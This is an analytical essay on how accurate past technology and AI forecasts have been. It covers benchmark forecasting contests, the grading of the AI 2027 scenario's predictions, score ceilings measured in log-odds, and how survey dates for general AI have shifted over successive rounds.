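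In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists served as judges, and four to ten of them judged each statement. A statement was fully correct if, by 2020, a system of that kind had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world. The judges could also give partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

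Forecasts about sensing, communication, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Robert Albright had found a similar difference in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), which examined forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. According to Kott and Perconti, he found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its steady gains in capability and falling costs were already visible in 1967.

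If he is right, those forecasters succeeded because the trends continued. The same method would have failed for clock speed after 2004. So although a high score in computing is good evidence that long trends can last, it gives little reason to think anyone can predict when one will end.

The lowest score comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Kott and Perconti report that, among the forecasts it audited, about 38 per cent of those up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14 per cent of those further ahead. To count as a success, an event had to happen within 30 per cent of the lead time on either side of its forecast date.

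This rule explains at least part of the gap. Suppose someone in 1990 forecast that a device would arrive in 2010. Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a success if the device arrived between 2004 and 2016. If it arrived in 2000, they would count a failure, but Kott and Perconti would count a success because the device existed by 2010. If it arrived in 2014, the verdicts would be reversed. The audits also covered different technologies, and Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so the scores would probably differ even under the same rule.

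Kott and Perconti made some choices that favour a high score. They left out vague statements, which is reasonable, and combined similar forecasts from different authors. They also removed qualifications, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", which could make a cautious forecaster look either better or worse. Their list includes one forecast that electromagnetic guns would operate on an aerial gunship and another that they would not be available on ground or air platforms. A reader in the 1990s would have had to choose between these contradictory forecasts, and the average score doesn't measure how well that reader would have done.

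They did not count important technologies that no one in their sources forecast, and they acknowledge this as a serious limitation. The audit can therefore find forecasts that failed to come true but not developments that forecasters missed.

None of the three audits examines turning points separately. Most of the forecasts they assess are about whether something will exist or happen by a certain date, and these can be right even if the forecaster is badly wrong about growth. For example, a 2001 forecast that desktop processors would run at more than 4 GHz by 2016 would have counted as correct under Kott and Perconti's rule, even if the forecaster had believed the roadmap's figure of 28.8 GHz for that year and so missed the bend.

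## AI forecasts scored against results

Most of the AI forecasts that anyone has checked against results are about *benchmarks*, fixed sets of problems on which a model's score is usually the percentage it solves. Forecasters have underestimated these scores more often than overestimated them. But they have overestimated other kinds of progress, and some well-informed people expected benchmark scores to rise faster than they did.

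### The first contests

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest for *superforecasters*, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They predicted AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The best model at the time had solved 6.9 per cent of the MATH problems, and the forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by mid-2022. The best score by then was 50.3 per cent, so their adjustment ratio (the forecast change divided by the actual change) was 0.13. They also underestimated progress on MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023.

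Reviewers disagree about whose forecasts were worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) ranks the superforecasters last and rates Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the forecasting website Metaculus as the best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. The two reviews may cover different experts, because the second also counts predictions that AI would need years to write a high school history essay.

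A larger tournament gave a more mixed result. In 2019 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with lead times from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. For each, he calculated the share of the crowd's probability that lay below the actual result. If forecasts are unbiased, these shares should spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, and a statistical test found no clear departure from an even spread.

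The spread was even overall, but the crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The finding of "no overall bias" therefore depends on the mix of questions. With more benchmark questions in the tournament, the forecasters would have appeared too cautious.

Prieto doubts that all the overestimates concern AI progress. Some of the computing questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and paper counts over six months can depend on conference deadlines. But the overestimates were large. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th percentiles. If the crowd were well calibrated, only a fifth of such results would fall that low.

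### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four of these covered AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages) and the date of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

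| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. They were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. If one advance would produce all four together, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 2 per cent, which is still a poor result but amounts to one error rather than four.

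Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on clean technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

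A general tendency to forecast near current levels cannot explain the tournament's results. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and clean technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on clean technology. Their lead on AI may reflect a habit of expecting progress in their own field rather than a better understanding of it. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

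Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extrapolates the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that both rules could do well because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly.

A tournament might have 18 questions on rare disasters, 18 on quantities that grow by 1 per cent a year, and two on quantities that double every year. Both rules give the same answer for disasters that have never happened, and their answers for the slow quantities differ by only 1 per cent per year of lead time. Only two of the 38 questions, those on the doubling quantities, produce very different answers. A forecaster who gives each disaster a 5 per cent chance, or expects the slow quantities to jump, loses a little accuracy on those questions.

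The no-change rule's success is therefore not evidence that it would have worked for AI benchmarks. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers to forecast 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the 421 participants' answers. The adjustment ratios in the table are calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

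| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result | Adjustment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
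| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.66 (in logarithms) |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 8.9 |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that the model starts with and 1 that of a good human solution. Revenue is the December figure times twelve.)

These forecasts were far from a no-change forecast. The forecasters correctly expected the FrontierMath score to rise twentyfold in a year. They were too low on three benchmarks, though the gap on RE-Bench was only 0.03, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. They also expected several times more change in public concern than occurred, though the ratio of 8.9 looks dramatic because the actual change was tiny.

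**Stale baselines.** While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The best reported score rose from 55 to 71.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and from 2 to about 24 per cent on FrontierMath. With the new scores as baselines, the ratio for SWE-bench Verified rises from 1.27 to 1.77, while the ratio for FrontierMath falls only from 0.98 to 0.96. The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly correct, but the median answer before the announcement was about 30 per cent too low, and the median answer after it was about 10 per cent too high, a slight overreaction to the news.

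The survey's revenue baseline was also out of date, because it used an August 2024 estimate for OpenAI. The true figure in December was about $6.4 billion. Correcting the baseline while keeping the $16 billion forecast lowers the ratio from 0.66 to 0.59. But if forecasters reached $16 billion by multiplying the baseline they were given, they would have applied the same growth of 3.4 times to the correct one. That gives a forecast of $21.8 billion and a ratio of 0.79, so perhaps a third of the apparent caution came from the survey's own baseline.

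The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had forecast revenue of $17 billion. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, but she then realised that the misreading made no difference because she had just multiplied the baseline by a growth factor. She still came third in the survey. She had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before o3.

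The AI Digest recruited participants mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Fast progress was unlikely to surprise these participants, so their good benchmark forecasts are weak evidence of what most experts expected. However, those who expected such machines by 2030 scored no better than the other participants.

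Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 70 to 87 per cent of the time for the five benchmarks, which is reasonably good calibration, but only 58 per cent of the time for revenue.

Forecasts about danger did less well. OpenAI rates how much its models could help with several kinds of serious harm, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise. The median probabilities were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for model autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always answering 50 per cent. This is very weak evidence, because there were only three questions and OpenAI decided the answers.

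### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a regular survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute tracks the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. The 339 experts include computer scientists and economists, so they are a broader group than the AI Digest's readers.

One LEAP question asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly, rather than how likely rapid progress was. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first reported the answer, 23 per cent, as an ordinary probability and corrected this after criticism. Questions of this kind are harder to score than questions about benchmarks.

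#### Hard programming problems

One of these concerned *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng et al., 2025), a benchmark built from problems set in international programming contests. In June 2025 the best model could not solve any of the hard problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December, the median expert forecast a best score on them of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks, so the best score for 2026 will be at least 33 per cent.

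However, the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment below the article. The best models had each solved one when the survey began, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The experts had forecast a rise from one problem to about two, an adjustment ratio of at most 0.28. Luck may have exaggerated the jump, since a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would solve five or more of the 15 problems about one time in six.

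Later results suggest that luck does not fully explain the underestimates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a best score of 53 per cent by the end of 2025. Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, had forecast 23 per cent for the end of 2026, well above the average. For FrontierMath he forecast 32 per cent by the end of 2026, again more than most panellists, and he reports an actual score of 94 per cent by September.

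#### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR measures AI models by their *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked people to forecast the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

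Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, so the baseline of 1.5 hours may already have been out of date when the survey opened. Nobody can compute a final adjustment ratio before the year ends, but the forecasts will be too low unless progress slows abruptly.

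The experts forecast that the time horizon would more than double, rather than stay near its current level. Their figure matches an older trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, so that 1.5 hours on 20 April becomes 3.4 or 3.5 hours by the end of December. They may have reached their figure another way. Doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours, close to the 6 hours that Todd forecast.

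#### Forecasts of AI forecasting

AI systems can now be tested as forecasters, which allows a rare direct comparison between expert judgement and an extrapolated trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters by Brier score, where lower is better. In October 2025 the best model in its sample scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, and model scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, the gap of 0.020 would close in about 15 months. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used this trend to project parity in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

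LEAP panellists expected AI to take longer to match superforecasters on ForecastBench than it probably did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median forecasts of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed.

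The institute claims only that AI has matched superforecasters, while the panel was asked about AI beating them, so the straight line has not clearly won. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, also objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, in which people worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little. A separate contest on Metaculus supports the institute's claim better than Good Judgment's doubts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters still led a team of the ten best AI systems, but by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025 their lead was 20 points.

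### Forecasts that were too fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) the group compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened, and found that progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

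The *pace* is the speed of actual change divided by the speed in the scenario. For a quantity that changes steadily, it is the reciprocal of the adjustment ratio, so a pace of 0.65 means the scenario predicted about 1.5 times as much change as occurred. The LEAP experts made a larger proportional error on hard programming problems, where they predicted too little change.

The average covers very different results:

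- On SWE-bench Verified the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5.
- The scenario put the leading company's value at $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that in October, so it took about six months from publication instead of two.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- METR's 80 per cent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's intended trajectory, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one it had published, which contained a graphing error.

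The overall figure also depends on how the group averaged its predictions. The 15 individual predictions have a mean pace of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The group preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which it considers less informative about what AI can do. That reason is sensible, and it counts in the group's favour that the choice made its own record look worse. In July 2026 the group revised the overall figure to "more like 75%".

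According to Todd, *AI 2027* was a *modal* forecast. Such a forecast describes one course of events that its authors consider especially likely, though they may expect things to take longer on average. *AI 2027*'s error of a third therefore does not show that its authors' median expectations were wrong by the same amount.

Todd also judges that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports worse results. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold came true. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the most publicized predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence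 about forecasters in general.

### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

A percentage score cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100, so it has to bend even if the models improve at a perfectly steady rate. Suppose a model's ability θ rises by one unit a year, and its score on a benchmark of difficulty d is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − d)))

This is the logistic curve again, with a ceiling that everyone knows.

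| θ − d | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Gain since the year before | | 3 | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 |

The model's underlying progress is steady throughout this example, but extending its score in a straight line gives forecasts that are too low near the floor and too high near the ceiling. Someone who extends the first gain will forecast about 11 per cent two years later, when the score will be 27 per cent. Someone who extends the gain from 50 to 73 per cent will forecast 96 per cent for the next year, when the score will be 88 per cent.

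Forecasters were too low on MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro, when the best scores were about 7 per cent, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, when the best score was already 72 per cent. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, the scores of OpenAI's general models rose only from 0 per cent in 2020 to 5 per cent in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts that this slow rise led many to expect that real progress would take years. In December 2024, o3 scored above 75 per cent.

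We can remove much of this effect by measuring scores in *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of problems solved. In the example above, the log-odds rise by exactly one every year. On this scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is nearly as large as one from 10 to 20 per cent, and more than three times as large as one from 10 to 12 per cent. Todd admits he did not fully appreciate this when he made his early forecasts.

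| Forecast | Starting score | Adjustment ratio in percentage points | Adjustment ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 contest | 6.9% | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 6.7% | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Cybench | 35% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 1.77 | 2.07 |

The floor therefore explains part of the two worst underestimates, but forecasters still expected less than half of the progress that occurred. The ceiling does not explain the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified, which is larger in log-odds. That benchmark may have had a lower effective ceiling. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested could together solve 87 per cent of the problems, so a single model would have needed to outperform all of them combined to reach the forecast of 88 per cent.

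Forecasters can overlook a ceiling. A few participants in the AI Digest survey predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores its designers thought possible.

Forecasts of AI time horizons can exceed what the tests are able to measure. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the time horizon at 50 per cent success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she reported that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours only weeks later. METR's range for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the longest tasks at least some of the time. Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by December, but doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it, so her new forecast may never be properly scored.

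### Anchoring, ignored trends or real acceleration?

Some participants explained their forecasts in writing, which economists and energy modellers in the older records rarely did. These few explanations suggest several causes, although people don't always know why they chose a number.

**Ignored trends.** The AI Digest's forecasters were furthest below the result on Cybench. Many who gave reasons pointed to the difficulty of the tasks and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that their models could help hackers. On OSWorld, those with low forecasts argued that models were bad at interpreting what is on a screen, but Epoch AI notes that models can do much of the benchmark without looking at the screen. These forecasters were wrong about what would hold progress back, which fits Ascher's assumption drag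 better than anchoring.

The evidence for anchoring is weak. Some forecasters reasoned from the old score of 55 per cent on SWE-bench Verified after o3 had reached 71.7 per cent, yet the median forecast was still too high. An outdated baseline clearly lowered the revenue forecasts, but forecasters reasonably multiplied it by two or three, so they were not reluctant to move away from it. The shift in FrontierMath forecasts after o3 also counts against anchoring, because the newer forecasts moved too far.

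Some forecasts were too low because growth actually accelerated, and revenue is the clearest case. Many forecasters wrote that they expected it to keep doubling or tripling each year. Tripling the corrected baseline gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so extrapolating the trend would have failed even with perfect data. Cotra's time-horizon forecast was also too low. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She forecast 24 because recent progress seemed faster, and within weeks she thought that was much too low.

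Todd explains his errors by saying that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the older rate, and his forecasts often fell halfway between. Suppose the fast trend doubles a quantity every four months and the slow one every seven. Over a year, the fast trend gives 3 doublings and the slow one about 1.7, so a forecaster who gives each even odds will expect about 2.4. The adjustment ratio in logarithms is then 0.79 if the fast trend continues, which makes the forecast look too cautious, and 1.38 if the slow one returns, which makes the same forecast look too bold.

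Statistical caution of this kind can justify mild underestimates, but not ratios as low as 0.26 or 0.42, and it becomes harder to defend as evidence builds up. Todd says he had corrected his approach by the end of 2025, while the LEAP experts' April 2026 forecast still matched the slower trend. However, most of these misses come from the same few years and the same surge in language models, so they are far from independent.

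Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, says the people with the best records of forecasting AI capabilities took steady trends on logarithmic charts seriously, even when the implied results sounded like science fiction. The records above mostly fit that view, but it comes from a period when the trends continued or steepened, whereas the trend in clock speed did not continue after 2004.

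Judgement could fall far short when forecasters had no trend to extend, as in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians have yet to validate it, which could take years, but according to Todd AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had himself given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a large gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas, which no benchmark measured.

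Revenue forecasts for 2026 suggest that forecasters may stay too cautious even after a recent miss. After revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, Planned Obsolescence forecast 3.6-fold growth for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, to $110 billion by December 2026. Superforecasters on LEAP expected $90 billion for the first two companies alone. According to Todd, those two had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high.

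## Revisions to forecast dates for general AI

*General AI* is a loose term for a system that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as people can. Most published dates for it are still in the future, so nobody can calculate how wrong they are. But forecasters revise their dates, and we can test those revisions without waiting.

### What revisions should look like

An and colleagues tested growth forecasts for slow updating by checking whether one revision predicted the next, and the same test works for forecast dates. A forecaster who expects next year's forecast to be five years earlier should make that change now, so revisions should average zero. Unlike the regression of errors on revisions, this test doesn't require knowing the outcome.

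If news justifies moving a forecast date from 2060 to 2040, a sound forecaster makes the whole change at once. One who instead closes half of the remaining gap each year will say 2050, then 2045, then 2042 or 2043, and anyone who notices the pattern can predict the next revision.

But a sound forecaster can also revise a forecast in the same direction for years. Suppose general AI will arrive in either 2035 or 2065, and the forecaster considers the two dates equally likely, for an average of 2050. Each year, the chance that a sign of rapid progress appears is 80 per cent if the true date is 2035 and 20 per cent if it is 2065.

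| Signs so far | Chance that the date is 2035 | Average date |
|---|---|---|
| None yet due | 50% | 2050 |
| One in one year | 80% | 2041 |
| Two in two years | 94% | 2037 |
| Three in three years | 98% | 2035 |

After the first sign, there is a 68 per cent chance of a second, which would move the forecast date about four years earlier, and a 32 per cent chance of none, which would move it nine years later. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average to zero, so the forecaster has nothing to correct. Yet if the true date is 2035, the first three revisions will all be towards earlier dates about half the time. All three then result from one fact the forecaster didn't know, that progress is fast.

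Most published dates are medians, which can move predictably even when the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives 2035 a 40 per cent chance and 2065 a 60 per cent chance, so the median is 2065. If next year's news is equally likely to raise the chance of 2035 to 60 per cent or lower it to 20, the expected chance is still 40 per cent. But the median will either move to 2035 or stay at 2065. Tracking the probability of arrival by a fixed year would be better, but forecasters publish this less often.

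### The published dates

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The earlier dates for occupations come from *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*.

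The years in brackets show when people made each forecast.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, all tasks | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 (2016), 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023), 2098 (2024) |
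| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes several tests, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 (July 2026) |
| LEAP experts | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (2026) |
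| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Late 2029 (2025), mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | The same | Early 2032 (2025), mid-2030 (April 2026) |

The LEAP date assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, so it is earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert sees an 80 per cent chance of arrival before 2100 and, if that happens, a 75 per cent chance of arrival by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, around 2057. Superforecasters also give an 80 per cent chance of arrival before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047.

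### Do the dates show slow updating?

The researchers' forecast date for AI that can do all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, another 13 years earlier in 2023, and another five in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. A constant 45-year wait would have put the 2024 forecast at 2069, so the researchers were not just repeating the same wait in each survey.

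Three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of slow updating, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The large revision also followed a year in which companies released ChatGPT and GPT-4. If those systems surprised researchers, a large revision was appropriate, and the further five-year revision could be a delayed response or a response to new progress.

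Other results also make the trend less clear. The date for all occupations first moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older poll in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050, roughly the dates that researchers gave a decade later. The poll used a different definition and different respondents, but if it were included, the forecasts would move later and then back again instead of steadily earlier.

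Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less in 2023. Of the 32 that Grace and colleagues could compare with the previous year, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Most of these tasks were expected within about ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but respondents still seem to have changed their minds more about general AI than about the steps towards it. The 2023 respondents expected AI to solve major open mathematical problems in 27 years, around 2050. The December 2024 survey that Todd cites, apparently the next round, put the date at about 2054. If the figures are comparable, the forecast moved about four years later, and less than two years after that AI began solving important open problems.

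Each round also has different respondents, so the averages don't show whether individuals updated slowly. Grace and colleagues found no notable effect from expanding the 2023 survey from two publication venues to six. Selection could still bias the average forecast dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field, but Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The response rate in the latest round was 10 per cent.

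LEAP offers a better test because the same people answer repeatedly. It has collected dates for general AI only once so far, but the Forecasting Research Institute has repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040. Answers are on a ten-point scale, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months in 2025–26, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants' answers changed by no more than a point, while 15 per cent rose and 11 per cent fell by more than a point. A third answer from the same people would show whether these changes predict further ones.

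The LEAP panel's dates for a nearer milestone do suggest trend damping. Experts expected METR's 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and in the same survey they gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters gave the same odds for 2028. The experts' forecasts imply about one and a quarter doublings in three or four years, whereas the time horizon had been doubling every seven months or faster. Even if it doubled only every seven months, it would pass eight hours in the second half of 2027. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but few of them can have simply extended the trend.

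The more frequently updated forecasts, the two Metaculus medians and Lifland's dates, moved earlier at some points in 2025 and 2026 and later at others. When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, Lifland's median for a coding milestone was 2030. By the end of 2025 he expected a slightly easier milestone in early 2032, and in April 2026 he moved that date to mid-2030. The group said that AI coding systems had improved faster than expected over the previous three to five months.

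Reversals like this count against slow updating, but repeated reversals would suggest overreaction, because each revision would make one in the opposite direction more likely. There are too few revisions to tell. In July 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier again, but clarified that its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. An author who had previously allowed for government restrictions could therefore publish an earlier date without expecting faster technical progress.

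### How the question changes the answer

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within set numbers of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers from 2023:

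| Milestone | Asked for a number of years | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 50% in 20 years | 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| All occupations | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years | 10% in 50 years |

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average forecast was that AI could do all tasks in 17 years among people asked to name years, and in 34 years among people asked to name probabilities. Respondents got one form of the question at random, so the form must have caused most of this difference.

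The gap between tasks and occupations was even larger. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents in 2023 expected occupations to take 69 years longer than tasks, and respondents in 2024 expected them to take 56 years longer.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the question about occupations drew later dates than the question about tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate could have made their final answer later, an effect similar to anchoring.

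These results do not show that researchers anchor on the current state of AI. The surveys varied the form of the question, but they did not give random groups different starting dates and measure how close each group's forecasts stayed to its starting date. The numbers in the question might have acted as anchors, but people given 10, 20 and 40 years did not simply put the 50 per cent point in the middle. The results do show that many researchers have no settled date in mind, so a prominent number could influence them more easily.

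These effects are larger than the 13-year revision in 2023, but they don't explain it, because AI Impacts combined both forms of the question in each round. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

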